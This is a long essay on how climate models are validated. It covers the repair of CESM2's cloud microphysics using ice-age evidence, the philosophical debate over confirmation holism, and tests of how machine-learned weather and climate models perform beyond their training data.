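In *LGM Paleoclimate Constraints Inform Cloud Parameterizations and Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity in CESM2*, Zhu, Otto-Bliesner and colleagues (2022) looked for the part of the model that caused the excess ice-age cooling. They already knew that CESM2 simulated a reasonable ice age with the old atmosphere component. So they put the old cloud schemes back one at a time, without retuning anything else, and ran each version for 100 years under both preindustrial and ice-age conditions. To save computing time, they used a coarser grid than the standard model's. They calculated the sensitivities in the table using a simplified ocean that reaches equilibrium within decades. For CESM2, this approach gives higher values than the straight-line method.

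| Version of CESM2 | Ice-age cooling after 100 years (°C) | Climate sensitivity (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| All new cloud schemes | 9.0 | 6.1 |
| Old turbulence scheme | 8.9 | 6.2 |
| Old microphysics scheme | 6.3 | 4.3 |
| Old ice-nucleation scheme | 5.9 | 3.8 |
| All old cloud schemes | 6.3 | 3.7 |
| New schemes, ice cap removed | 6.9 | 5.0 |
| New schemes, shorter time step | 8.2 | 4.8 |
| New schemes, both changes | 6.4 | 4.0 |

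Restoring the old turbulence scheme made almost no difference, but restoring either the old microphysics or the old ice nucleation brought the simulated ice age cooling within the range estimated from geological evidence.

Zhu and colleagues looked for a fault in the new schemes rather than going back to an old one, because the new schemes had a better basis in theory and had improved the clouds over the Southern Ocean.

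They found that the microphysics scheme capped the number of ice particles in a cloud. Programmers had added the cap years earlier to stop the old nucleation scheme from producing too many particles when the model took long time steps. Nobody had updated it to allow for the new scheme's additional sources of ice. New freezing could therefore increase the mass of ice but not the number of particles, so the crystals grew too large and fell out too quickly.

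Removing the cap considerably reduced the ice-age cooling, but clouds at a height of about 7 km over the northern middle latitudes now had more than 900 ice particles per liter, roughly ten times as many as aircraft and other instruments have measured. The model was calculating the microphysics in steps of 600 seconds, which is long compared with some of the processes involved. With steps of 150 seconds, the number fell to about 100 per liter. Shortening the steps below 75 seconds made little difference to the particle numbers or the cloud feedback, a sign that the steps were short enough to calculate both accurately.

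The final version removes the old cap, uses 75-second steps and is slightly retuned. The retuning includes a new, much higher cap that matters mainly in the stratosphere. The final version's sensitivity is 3.9°C by the straight-line method, compared with 5.3°C for the original. Its simulated ice age is 6.7°C colder than the preindustrial climate after 500 years and would probably end up about 7.3°C colder, slightly outside the geological range.

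The simulated present climate remained realistic. The model still warmed by about 1.1°C between 1850 and 2014, and its cloud cover matched satellite observations better, especially in the Arctic. Some results became slightly worse. For example, the error in average rainfall rose from 9.6% to 11.2%.

### Why a century of warming did not reveal it

The repair changed the sensitivity by more than a quarter but left the simulated warming since 1850 about the same. This is partly because the same cloud formulas affect both sensitivity and aerosol cooling. The repair weakened the cloud feedback, which reduced the warming, but it also weakened the cooling effect of aerosols on clouds from 1.7 to 1.3 W/m², which increased it.

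Much of the stronger cloud feedback in the new generation of models is over the Southern Ocean, where the sea carries heat down efficiently, so extra sunlight takes a long time to warm the surface. When Zhu and colleagues estimated sensitivity from only the first 20 years after quadrupling carbon dioxide, the original and repaired models differed by just 0.2°C, because the large difference between them came from the later decades.

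According to CESM's newsletter (2026), Margaret Duffy and colleagues found that the two versions gave practically identical results through the twentieth century and, under a high-emissions scenario, through the twenty-first. The versions diverged only under more extreme changes. The fault may therefore hardly matter for a projection of global temperature in 2100, but it matters a great deal for the eventual warming.

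Another few decades of temperature records might therefore not have exposed the fault. The two versions behave like the two formulas that agree from 0 to 3, except that here researchers had ice age data from far outside the range where the versions agree.

### Does a colder past validate a warmer future?

Those data come from a climate colder than today's, while the predictions are for a warmer one. Across the eight versions of CESM2 in the table, the strength of the cloud feedback in the ice age had a correlation of 0.95 with its strength under doubled carbon dioxide. This is good evidence that the same processes act in both cases in CESM2, but weaker evidence about the real atmosphere, because all eight versions share most of their code.

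The conversion of ice to liquid affects clouds more in a warming climate than in a cooling one, and in CESM2 the feedback from reflected sunlight was on average 0.11 W/m² per degree stronger under doubled carbon dioxide. Simulations with another model, covering climates from nearly frozen to nearly ice-free, suggest that the preindustrial climate was close to the most stable point. In that model, sensitivity increased in colder climates mainly because of snow, ice and the temperature profile of the air, and in warmer climates mainly because of clouds. A model could therefore simulate the ice age correctly and still be wrong about clouds in a hotter world.

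Slow changes in ocean currents also complicate the comparison. In an earlier version of CESM, these changes increased the ice-age cooling from 5.3 to 6.8°C, and a simple calculation that ignored them overestimated the model's sensitivity by about 25%.

Evidence from warm periods is therefore especially valuable. The early Eocene, about 50 million years ago, had an extreme greenhouse climate. The Pliocene, about 3 million years ago, was milder, with roughly as much carbon dioxide as today. The original CESM2 made both periods too warm. Together with too much cooling in the ice age, this suggests that the model responds too strongly in general. If the error had appeared only in the ice age, it might have come from the ice sheets or some other feature of cold climates.

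The ice age was an independent test of the original CESM2, whose developers had concentrated on matching present-day observations. Zhu and colleagues made the repaired version, PaleoCalibr (for "paleoclimate-calibrated"), by looking for changes that would make the simulated ice age warmer. The improved match was therefore expected, and the ice age is not an independent test of this version. If the model also had a fault that made the ice age too warm, they would not have found it this way.

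Still, the team did more than tune the model to the right temperature. Several versions simulated the ice age acceptably, and the researchers chose among them on physical grounds. Other work, on Arctic clouds, had already identified the fault in the cap, and the test of shorter time steps did not depend on geological data. The repair would have been justified even if nobody had known how cold the ice age was, though it might have seemed unimportant.

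Zhu and colleagues did not let vegetation respond to the ice-age climate, because that would have added more than 1°C of cooling and taken the model well outside the range estimated from geological evidence. They argue that the vegetation formulas were designed for the present climate and may fail in a much colder one with less carbon dioxide. The argument is reasonable, but the decision is hard to judge because the model's match with the geological evidence depends on it.

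The Eocene would be a fairer test of the repaired model because it did not guide the repair, and the researchers were working on that test when they published. Others are trying to use several periods together. At a conference in May 2026, V. Cooper reported that combining ancient climates with the historical record narrows estimates of climate sensitivity and future warming, provided the analysis accounts for differences in the geographical pattern of warming. The abstract is in EGU's *Climate Sensitivity, Radiative Feedbacks, and the Pattern Effect* (2026).

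### Testing cloud formulas in weather forecasts

Past climates test the whole model, while short weather forecasts come closer to testing the clouds alone. A forecast starts from observed winds, temperatures and humidity, so for the first few hours the conditions around each cloud are nearly right, and errors in other parts of the model have had little time to build up or cancel out.

In 2020, Keith Williams and colleagues at the Met Office, Britain's national weather service, used this approach on their own climate model. Its latest version had also become much more sensitive after changes to its clouds and aerosols. They ran short forecasts with the old and new physics and found that the changes that had raised the sensitivity also improved the forecasts.

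That is a success for the new cloud physics. The test also covers some future conditions, because a cloud responds to the air around it, and an unusually warm day over the Southern Ocean today may resemble an ordinary day there in 2100. But a forecast of a few hours cannot test slow responses, and it could miss an error in the cloud feedback large enough to change the model's climate sensitivity substantially.

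The forecast and ice age results come from different models, but they would be compatible even if they came from the same one. A new formula can describe clouds better than the old one and still make the complete model worse, if the old formula's errors had been canceling others or if the surrounding code, like the cap in CESM2, doesn't suit the new formula.

### The argument that nobody can judge the parts

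Lenhard and Winsberg (2010) argue in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism* that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to know how much each part of a climate model contributes to its successes and failures. They call this confirmation holism, because evidence then supports or counts against only the model as a whole.

The cloud, ocean and land modules exchange information throughout a run, so the output comes from their interaction and cannot be neatly attributed to individual modules. Programmers also add kludges, inelegant fixes that make the model work at the time but may not suit later versions. New code comes to depend on the old code, including the kludges, until any of it is difficult to replace. Lenhard and Winsberg conclude from this that models from different centers will probably keep giving different forecasts.

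Lenhard (2016), in *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity*, extends the argument to simulation in general. A typical cloud scheme has more than two dozen adjustable numbers, most of them without a clear physical meaning. Modelers choose the values by looking at the behavior of the whole model, such as how cloudy the tropics are, so the values compensate for errors elsewhere. Lenhard adds that a cloud scheme makes no definite prediction until modelers set its numbers, so nobody can check the formula separately from the values.

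Such problems also occur where the underlying theory is excellent. Chemists calculate molecular properties with an approximation to quantum mechanics that became accurate enough for their purposes only after they added more adjustable parameters. Lenhard also visited engineers who simulated a chemical plant with commercial software. They knew the software was poor but could not see its code, so they altered their own code until the whole simulation behaved as expected. If the supplier later corrected the software, the engineers' results could get worse.

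This directly challenges the validation pyramid, which depends on a component staying the same between its test at the base and its use in the complete system. If modelers retune the component in the complete system, the earlier test no longer fully applies. But Lenhard accepts that holism comes in degrees and that programmers could avoid much of it by regularly cleaning up their code, though he complains that they rarely have the time.

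*Are GCMs obsolete?* (Balaji, Couvreux and colleagues, 2022) takes a more favorable view of tuning, as a way to learn how a model works. If no values of the adjustable numbers let a formula satisfy the known constraints, the formula must be wrong. This test partly answers Lenhard because it doesn't rely on one choice of values. But trying just one high and one low value for each of 24 numbers, in every combination, would take almost 17 million runs, so modelers need statistical shortcuts.

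### The reply from successful diagnosis

O'Loughlin, in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, replies that climate scientists regularly do what Lenhard and Winsberg consider impossible. In one case from 1995, several of 15 atmosphere models implied that the oceans carried heat in the wrong direction across much of the Southern Hemisphere. Peter Gleckler and colleagues suspected the clouds. When they replaced the models' cloud effects on radiation with observed ones and recalculated the heat transport, its direction was correct.

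In another, Giovanni Pitari and colleagues compared four models of what would happen if people sprayed sulfur into the stratosphere to cool the Earth. The only model that left out chemical reactions on the surfaces of the sulfur particles gave different ozone losses from the rest, and the researchers could explain step by step how this omission caused the difference.

O'Loughlin also questions the evidence for holism. Lenhard and Winsberg's examples of failure come from projects that compared dozens of models. Those models differed in many ways and no one person knew them all well, which could explain the failures even if each team understood its own model. In 1979, the climatologist Stephen Schneider proposed that modelers change only one thing at a time to learn about cause and effect. Large comparison projects cannot do this.

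Another objection to holism is that no diagnosis could refute it if a critic can always answer that a cloud scheme caused an error only in combination with everything else. O'Loughlin's example is CESM2 itself, whose developers ran it nearly 300 times to find out why new emissions data had disrupted its surface temperatures, and identified the clouds as the main cause. That number may overstate the effort spent on this one problem, because a timeline from the CESM project (2026) lists 299 configurations for the whole development of CESM2 between 2010 and 2018.

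### How far CESM2 supports each side

The later diagnosis by Zhu and colleagues is stronger evidence for O'Loughlin's view. They followed Schneider's rule, narrowed the problem from the atmosphere to two cloud schemes, and found a specific fault with a physical explanation. This should not have worked if the parts of CESM2 could not be judged separately.

But the table also supports part of the holist argument. Restoring the old microphysics reduced the ice-age cooling by 2.7°C, and restoring the old ice nucleation reduced it by 3.1°C. If the effects were independent, restoring all the old schemes would have reduced it by about 6°C, but the actual reduction was 2.7°C. The two schemes affect the same ice, so the error can't be divided between them.

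The effects of the more detailed changes came closer to adding up. Removing the cap lowered the sensitivity by 1.1°C and shortening the time step lowered it by 1.3°C, a total of 2.4°C. Making both changes together lowered it by 2.1°C. At this level of detail, scientists can say roughly how much each fault contributed. Whether a model's parts can be judged separately may therefore depend on how the model is divided into parts.

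The cap is also a good example of a kludge. It suited the model programmers wrote it for, stayed in the code after it was no longer needed, and then distorted a better formula. Lenhard and Winsberg were right about how such faults arise, but went too far in suggesting that nobody can find them.

*On the links between ice nucleation, cloud phase, and climate sensitivity* complicates this diagnosis. It also finds that the new microphysics had weakened ice nucleation, partly because of a fault in the model, but that this weakening made the balance of ice and liquid in the clouds more realistic. When the researchers used satellite data to constrain that balance, very different treatments of ice nucleation all gave a strongly amplifying cloud feedback, as in the original CESM2. The fault may have compensated for another error, so fixing the fault may have lowered the model's climate sensitivity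 partly for the wrong reason.

Observations suggest a possible second error. Some new models, including CESM2, now have too much liquid and too little ice in clouds over the Southern Ocean. These models leave out processes in which existing ice particles break up or splinter into more. Adding these processes to CESM2 increased the number of ice particles in moderately cold clouds by a factor of ten to a thousand.

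*Fixing High-ECS Models* (2022), a philosophy conference paper about this case, concludes that replacing schemes one at a time can do much to overcome holism, but that a repair may work only because something elsewhere in the model compensates for it.

### High-sensitivity models today

The IPCC no longer bases its estimate of warming on a simple average of all models. Balaji and colleagues note that many of the newest models had sensitivities outside the range the IPCC considered very likely. The IPCC therefore relied more on emulators, which are simple, fast models that reproduce the global behavior of complex ones and that scientists can adjust to agree with other evidence. Many researchers also leave out the most sensitive models, as in Hausfather's filtered group, but this approach is not settled, since the newer grading favors some "hot" models.

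CESM2's warming over the first several decades of rising carbon dioxide is similar to its predecessor's, so excluding it from every study because of its eventual warming would discard useful simulations. There is much more reason for caution in studies of very high carbon dioxide levels or the distant past.

The first version of the US Department of Energy's climate model, E3SM, was very sensitive to carbon dioxide, as CESM2 is, and matched the historical record poorly. The third version closely matches observed temperatures, according to Sandia's *DOE's next-generation climate model empowers national security planning*. But CESM2 also fit recent observations and still produced too much cooling in the ice age, so E3SM's match is weak evidence that its sensitivity is right.

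NCAR planned to release CESM3 in June 2026 and had tried 302 configurations by early February. A presentation from CESM (2025) reported that a development version reproduced land warming much better than CESM2, which had warmed too little over land for much of the twentieth century. The team suspected that the improvement came from weaker aerosol effects. Aerosol forcing was −1.65 W/m² in CESM2 and −0.5 W/m² in an early version of CESM3.

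Simpson (2026), in *The current performance of CESM3 development simulations*, describes "lots of tuning" over the following year. The El Niño cycle and the winds of the Southern Hemisphere improved, while the northern jet streams got worse. One of two versions from December 2025 unexpectedly failed to warm in the late twentieth century. The developers first suspected aerosols, but the forcing was nearly the same in both versions. They then looked at a slow, unrealistic oscillation in the Southern Ocean, and started new runs from different points in it to see whether the warming would appear.

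## Machine-learned models in a warmer climate and in record weather

Zhu and colleagues could trace CESM2's excess cooling to a cap and a time step because people had written its cloud formulas to represent known processes. Researchers can now produce cloud formulas by machine learning, in which a program adjusts thousands or millions of numbers until its output matches a set of examples. The resulting formula can match the examples very closely, but nobody derived it from assumptions about clouds or air, so there are none to check when conditions change.

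Weather and climate modelers use machine learning in two main ways. One is a hybrid model, in which a learned component replaces one or more parameterizations while the rest of the model still solves the equations of physics. To train a convection component, for example, researchers run a more detailed simulation and record the temperature and humidity in each column of air, and the heating and drying that convection caused there. They then fit the component to predict the heating and drying from the temperature and humidity.

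A whole learned model has no equations of motion. It takes the state of the global atmosphere, x, at one time and computes the state a few hours later:

x(t + Δt) = M(x(t), θ)

Here θ stands for all the fitted numbers. The program forecasts ten days ahead by feeding each result back in as the next starting point. Most of these models are trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather that combines observations with a physical model.

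How a learned formula behaves outside the range of its training examples depends on the method. A linear regression continues its straight line. A random forest sorts each new case into groups of similar training examples and averages their outputs, so its prediction for an extreme case is close to its prediction for the nearest familiar one. A neural network has no such simple rule. *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning* (Beucler, Gentine and colleagues, 2021) shows that training networks on the same data in different ways can lead to drastically different predictions outside the range of those data. This is the same problem as with the two formulas that agree from 0 to 3, except that a network has far more adjustable numbers.

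A learned model sometimes works outside the range of its training data and sometimes fails within it, so the highest and lowest training values of each input do not reliably show where the model is valid.

### A convection scheme trained on one climate

O'Gorman and Dwyer (2018) ran an early test of a learned component inside a climate model, reported in *Using machine learning to parameterize moist convection*. They trained the component to imitate a conventional convection scheme instead of real convection, so they always knew the correct output. The simulated planet had no land and no seasons. Its average surface temperature was about 15°C in the control climate and 6.5°C higher in the warm climate.

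The component was a random forest of ten decision trees, fitted to 700,000 examples. It took the surface pressure, along with the temperature and humidity at 21 heights, and predicted the heating and moistening at each height.

In the control climate, the machine-learned scheme explained 82% of the variation in heating and moistening in examples that O'Gorman and Dwyer had kept out of the training, and it ran three times as fast as the original scheme. The climate model that used it reproduced the average control climate and even the heaviest daily rainfall.

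In the warm climate, the same component produced changes in tropical rainfall that were wrong and much too large. Within about 25° of the equator, its predictions of convective heating had no skill. The air there was hotter than in any training example, and the convection reached higher.

They then trained a component only on the warm climate, and it simulated both climates well, because the middle latitudes of the warm planet resemble the tropics of the control planet. To check this explanation, they trained another version only on the parts of the warm planet more than 25° from the equator. It failed in the warm tropics, as expected, but still predicted the control tropics well. The training data therefore usually contain a suitable example at some other latitude when a planet cools, but they contain nothing hot enough to represent the tropics when it warms.

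The random forest failed even though its predictions conserved energy and never included negative rainfall in either climate. It met these physical constraints because each prediction is an average of training examples, all of which met them. But a component can release the right total amount of heat at the wrong height.

This was a severe test because the warming was large and a planet without seasons or El Niño provides a narrow range of examples. Beucler and colleagues reported that a neural network for similar processes worked under 1–2°C of warming but made large errors at 4°C. Two other networks, one for small-scale ocean currents and one for classifying thunderstorms, still worked well in a warmer climate. That may be because they relied heavily on velocities, which warming changes only slightly.

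### Re-expressing the inputs

Beucler and colleagues based a method on this observation. They re-express the inputs as quantities whose range hardly changes with warming, much as engineers describe a flow by its Reynolds number rather than by the size of the wing.

Suppose the warmest air in the training climate is at 24°C and sea-level pressure, and the new climate is 8°C warmer:

| | Training climate, 24°C | New climate, 32°C |
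|---|---|---|
| Most vapor the air can hold | 18.8 g/kg | 30.1 g/kg |
| Vapor at 80% relative humidity | 15.0 g/kg | 24.1 g/kg |
| Relative humidity | 80% | 80% |

A network that takes the amount of vapor as its input has to extrapolate, because 24.1 g/kg is almost 30% more than the air in the training climate could hold. Using relative humidity as the input avoids this extrapolation, because its value is within the range of the training data.

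The temperature of 32°C is also outside the training range. Beucler and colleagues replace temperature with buoyancy, which measures how much lighter than its surroundings a parcel of air would be if it rose from near the surface. When a whole column warms, the parcel and its surroundings warm together, so buoyancy changes much less than temperature does. They divide the third input, the heat that evaporation carries up from the surface, by a measure of how far the air is from saturation. The result depends mainly on the wind.

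They trained networks on a simulated ocean-covered planet 4°C colder than a reference climate, then tested them on one 4°C warmer than the reference. They had chosen the re-expressions by their performance in the reference climate, so the warmest climate was used only for testing. The table gives the mean squared error, in (W/m²)².

| Method | Training climate | 8°C warmer | Same temperature, with continents |
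|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, original inputs | 288 | 759 | 242 |
| Neural network, original inputs | 172 | 2,167 | 1,098 |
| Neural network, re-expressed inputs | 169 | 422 | 297 |

Re-expressing the inputs cut the typical error in the warm climate from about 47 to 21 W/m², close to the 19 W/m² of a network trained directly on that climate. The networks with the original and re-expressed inputs fit the training climate almost equally well, so no test in that climate could have revealed the difference.

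The ordinary network also fit the cold training climate much better than the linear regression did, but it did nearly three times worse in the warm climate. Its error in the warm climate grew as it trained longer on the cold one.

In the last column, where the researchers added continents, re-expression helped, but the simple regression still did better. They had designed the new inputs for a change in temperature, and evaporation doesn't follow the same rule over land as over the ocean. Combining the new inputs with standard techniques against overfitting reduced the error to 224.

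All these figures come from tests in which the network received correct inputs at every step. In a running climate model, the network's errors would change the temperature and humidity it receives next, which could push these inputs outside the range it was trained on. Good results in these tests are therefore necessary but not sufficient for reliable climate predictions, just as having separately adequate models was not sufficient for Helios.

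The method requires someone to know which quantities stay stable, and why. Liu and O'Gorman (2025), in *CERA*, tried to find such quantities automatically. Their network compresses the temperature and humidity at each height into a few new quantities. Training penalizes the network if the distribution of these quantities differs between the present climate and one 4°C warmer. This requires temperatures and humidities from the warmer climate, but not the heating and rainfall that convection would produce there. The table shows the share of variation that each approach explained.

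| Inputs | Training climate | 4°C warmer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Relative humidity and buoyancy | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| Found by the program | 0.75 | 0.53 |

The program's quantities did better on average than those chosen by experts, but the results varied more from one training run to the next. Even the best approach lost almost a third of its skill. Matching the distributions also doesn't guarantee that a given value has the same effect in both climates. For relative humidity, there is at least a physical argument for expecting similar effects.

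### Cyclones stronger than any in the training data

Researchers can test a whole learned model beyond its training range, without waiting for a warmer climate, by removing the strongest tropical cyclones from its training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with FourCastNet in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but too rare to appear in the record.

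They removed every sample in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hPa, which eliminated nearly all storms of Category 3 to 5. This removed a quarter of the data, so for comparison they made another training set of the same size by randomly removing samples without such storms. They trained five networks on each set and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, in which the pressure fell below 970 hPa.

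The networks trained on strong storms forecast the intensification fairly well, though they made the storms somewhat too weak. In forecasts from the networks trained without strong storms, the pressure hardly fell below 980 hPa. If a storm was already stronger than any in their training data when the forecast began, these networks predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds increased by 140 km/h in a day, all their forecasts showed weakening at first.

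Ordinary scores did not reveal this because all versions were about equally accurate for global weather, weak cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones. A forecaster using the restricted version would have had no warning that it was about to miss a dangerous storm.

Sun and colleagues also trained versions without strong storms in just one ocean basin, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. These versions forecast Category 5 storms in that basin much better than the version trained without strong storms in any basin. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, the forecasts were about as good as those of the fully trained version.

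Storms outside the tropics did not help in the same way. The restricted training data still included many midlatitude storms with pressures below 988 hPa, but these get their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, whereas tropical cyclones get theirs from condensing water vapor. The two kinds of storm also differ in how pressure relates to wind. Training data that covers a storm's pressure is therefore not enough if the examples come from another kind of storm.

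The researchers then checked whether the model reproduced a basic balance of forces in cyclones. Above the layer of air next to the surface, the inward pressure force roughly balances the outward effects of rotation. Neither the fully trained version nor the restricted one reproduced this balance within about 200 km of the center. A model can therefore forecast strong storms fairly well even if it gets the relationship between their wind and pressure wrong.

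The experiment used one fairly old model because training 25 networks from scratch on newer designs would have cost too much. Newer models forecast cyclones better in several respects. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, compared learned models with the physical ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). An ensemble is a set of slightly different forecasts whose spread indicates the uncertainty. Google DeepMind's FGN forecast location better than the physical ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they scored in 2025, but it still underestimated peak winds, which the ensemble reproduced more closely.

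*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a learned model that largely removes this weakness. Its developers trained it on a dedicated cyclone database as well as global weather data, and it forecasts intensity better than specialized physical models do. This is a major practical success, but the database included strong storms, so this success doesn't show how well the model would forecast a storm stronger than any on record.

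### Dubai's record rain

In April 2024, a storm brought Dubai about 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, averaged over a box 100 km wide. The highest total for that area in the training data was 33 mm. Two learned models, GraphCast and AIFS, predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead. A third, FuXi, predicted the storm but with less than 33 mm of rain.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, considered two explanations. The models might have extrapolated from weaker storms near Dubai, or they might have learned from similar but stronger storms elsewhere, which the researchers call translocation. To find out which, they trained GraphCast further on data that left Dubai's rainfall unchanged but capped rainfall in similar storms elsewhere at 30 mm. The new version still predicted the winds and pressures correctly, and its global scores hardly changed,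 but its rainfall forecast for Dubai fell to just over 30 mm.

The success therefore depended on storms in other places. Similarly, O'Gorman and Dwyer's component learned about the control tropics from the middle latitudes of a warmer planet. In both cases, the training data included the process under the relevant conditions, but only at other locations. The steel rod was a similar case, because its strain had already been tested even though its length was new.

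Suitable training examples still do not guarantee a good forecast. Sun and colleagues chose the five heaviest rainfalls from storms of this type between 2020 and 2023, each around 90 to 100 mm in 12 hours. The training data included a similar storm with 126 mm, but GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 mm. Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to the rarity of such storms and partly to neural networks' tendency to smooth out small features.

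ECMWF's physical model also forecast the Dubai storm well, so the case shows only that learned models can match a physical model when forecasting a local record.

### Record heat, cold and wind

Two groups that tested learned models on record-breaking weather reached opposite conclusions in 2026. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast. They counted a value as a record if it exceeded every value for the same place and month in the training period, 1979–2017. *AI Weather Forecasting* (Engelke, 2026), a presentation by one of the researchers, reports that the learned models did not yet outperform the physical one on heat, cold and wind records. The learned models underestimated both how often records occurred and how extreme they were, especially for heat.

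Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, reply that this comparison was unfair. The learned models in Zhang's test minimize squared error, so they predict the average of the possible outcomes, whereas a single run of a physical model produces one possible outcome.

Suppose a day's high is equally likely to be 34 or 40°C, and 40 would be a record. A forecast of 37 is always wrong by 3 degrees, so its average squared error is 9. A forecast of 40 is right half the time and wrong by 6 degrees otherwise, so its average squared error is 18. By this measure, 37 is the better forecast. But if researchers look only at the days when a record occurred, 40 appears better, because it is exactly right on those days and 37 is 3 degrees too low.

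Wessel and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing two learned ensembles, GenCast and FGN, with ECMWF's physical ensemble on forecasts of heat over land in 2022. Three days ahead, FGN's Brier score (the mean squared error of the forecast probabilities) for record heat was 24% better than the physical ensemble's, and GenCast's was 21% better. Depending on how far ahead the forecast was made, 39–45% of records were hotter than every member of the physical ensemble, compared with 9–17% for FGN and 11–21% for GenCast.

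Part of this gap arose because the physical ensemble's members were too similar to one another and too cool, which forecasters can correct statistically. After a standard correction, the physical ensemble missed only 9–16% of records entirely, but the learned ensembles still had better Brier scores.

This is convincing evidence that the best current learned forecasts of heat are better than the physical ones, including for record heat. It does not cover cold or wind, and Chalumeau and colleagues' results for cyclones suggest that wind is harder. It is also weaker evidence about extrapolation than the word "record" implies, because Wessel and colleagues defined records separately for each place, month and time of day. An unprecedented April afternoon in one country may be ordinary in July or a few hundred kilometers to the south, so the network may have trained on many such days.

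### From forecasts to climate runs

Long climate runs are a harder test for learned models than short weather forecasts. A forecast starts from observations, which already include whatever warming has occurred, whereas in a climate run the model has to produce the warmer atmosphere itself and keep it realistic for decades. Work cited in Sun and colleagues' cyclone study suggests that short forecasts by learned models perform relatively well under climate change.

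NeuralGCM, which Google researchers introduced in 2024, is a hybrid model that solves the equations for large-scale atmospheric motion and uses neural networks for the rest. It could simulate several decades of recent climate when given observed sea temperatures, but its developers reported that it does not extrapolate to substantially different future climates. Including established physical equations did not by itself extend the range of climates in which the learned part works.

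Learned models run thousands of times faster than physics-based ones, so researchers hope to use them to simulate very long periods and count the rarest storms. Sun and colleagues warn that if a model can't learn about the strongest storms from weaker ones, a 10,000-year simulation may contain no reliable information about storms stronger than those in its few decades of training data.

### Three kinds of understanding

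*Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence* (O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of understanding that can support trust in a learned or physical model.

Instrumental understanding is knowing how well the model performs, such as its error on a given test. The comparisons of record heat and the checks of old climate projections against later warming both provide this.

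Statistical understanding is knowing how a model's outputs depend on its inputs. Researchers usually get it by changing an input and observing the output, without looking inside the model. When Beucler and colleagues did this with their networks that used the original inputs, moisture high in the atmosphere seemed to affect the drying far below, which is physically doubtful. With the re-expressed inputs, heating at a given height depended mostly on conditions near that height. Such results are useful, but different methods can give incompatible explanations of the same prediction.

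Component-level understanding is the ability to identify which part of a model causes a success or failure. O'Loughlin and colleagues count the repair of CESM2 as an example and also describe cases in machine learning. An early version of FourCastNet became unstable in forecasts longer than about ten days. Its developers traced the problem to a mathematical step that treats the globe as a flat map whose opposite edges join, which fails at the poles. When they replaced it with a version designed for a sphere, the model ran stably for up to a year. They probably would not have found this step if they had known only how the outputs depended on the inputs.

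Beucler and colleagues built layers into a neural network that force it to conserve energy and water. An unconstrained network was more accurate in the training climate, but the constrained one did better in a climate 4°C warmer. A third network, which only incurred a penalty for violating the conservation laws, also did better than the unconstrained one in the warmer climate. The improvement therefore didn't require building the laws in, though doing so made it easier to explain. Beucler and colleagues add that large errors remained in the warmer climate even with exact conservation.

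O'Loughlin and colleagues use "component" for any functional unit of a model, including a layer of a neural network. Unlike a drag formula or a cloud scheme, a layer does not usually represent one physical process. Finding the layer that makes a forecast unstable helps researchers repair the network, but it doesn't show whether the network will respond correctly to air warmer than any in its training data. To judge that, researchers need to know which physical relationship the network has captured and which local variables it depends on. They know more of this about a learned convection scheme with re-expressed inputs than about a whole learned model, although nobody can read the relationship off the scheme's fitted numbers.

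O'Loughlin and colleagues also suggest a project to compare learned models systematically. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past (2026)* cites the first phase of such a project, AIMIP, from the same year.

### Could more data or more tests replace it?

When a learned model fails because its training data lack warm examples, adding some can help. O'Gorman and Dwyer's component simulated both climates well after training on examples from both. But nobody has observations from the end of this century, so the warm examples have to come from a simulation, and Liu and O'Gorman point out that such simulations are difficult to validate. Trusting the learned component then requires trusting the detailed simulation behind it, which has its own uncertain components that need to be checked.

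It is also hard to know whether the training data cover a wide enough range of conditions. In the Dubai storm, the northward wind and the humidity were both high, but the area had seen values as high before. Their combination was new, and it carried an unprecedented amount of moisture into the region. Checking each input separately against its past range would have shown nothing unusual. With dozens of inputs per column of air, or millions for the whole globe, no training set can include every combination.

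Physical knowledge still helps when the training data cover a wide range of climates. Beucler and colleagues trained networks on both their coldest and warmest climates, with increasing amounts of data. Networks given the re-expressed inputs had smaller errors in about 95% of the comparisons.

A more serious alternative is to repeatedly withhold the strongest storms, the hottest years or whole regions from a model's training data and test whether it predicts them. If it succeeded at a wide variety of such tests, there would be good reason to trust it a similar distance beyond the data it was trained on, even if nobody understood its parts. This would count against the claim that only knowledge of the parts can justify extrapolation.

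But someone has to judge whether the new case is similar to the tests. Training on midlatitude storms did not prepare FourCastNet for tropical ones, whereas training on tropical storms in another ocean did. A tester who knew no meteorology might have measured similarity by central pressure and expected the midlatitude storms to be enough. Sun and colleagues explain the result by what drives each kind of storm, which requires knowledge of the process, though not of the network. For the climate of 2100, testers can withhold recent decades from training, but those decades cover only a modest warming. Liu and O'Gorman therefore suggest that a realistic first use would be to train on recent decades and predict the next few.

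A cheaper safeguard would be an alarm that sounds when a model leaves familiar conditions. Engelke describes one that uses a panel of separately trained networks, f₁ to f_B, and measures how much they disagree about a case x:

S(x) = ½ × the average of |fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)|² over all pairs i and j

Researchers calculate S for many ordinary cases and set the threshold at the value that only 5% of them exceed. A new case above the threshold triggers the alarm. The method requires no knowledge of what happens inside the networks, and it guarantees a false alarm rate of at most about 5% if future ordinary cases resemble those used to set the threshold.

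It is not similarly guaranteed to catch every unfamiliar case. Engelke developed it on a crude three-equation model of convection, which is far simpler than the atmosphere. Networks trained on the same data can also make the same mistake. When Sun and colleagues started their five restricted networks from slightly different versions of the weather before Hurricane Lee, all 255 forecasts showed the storm initially weakening.
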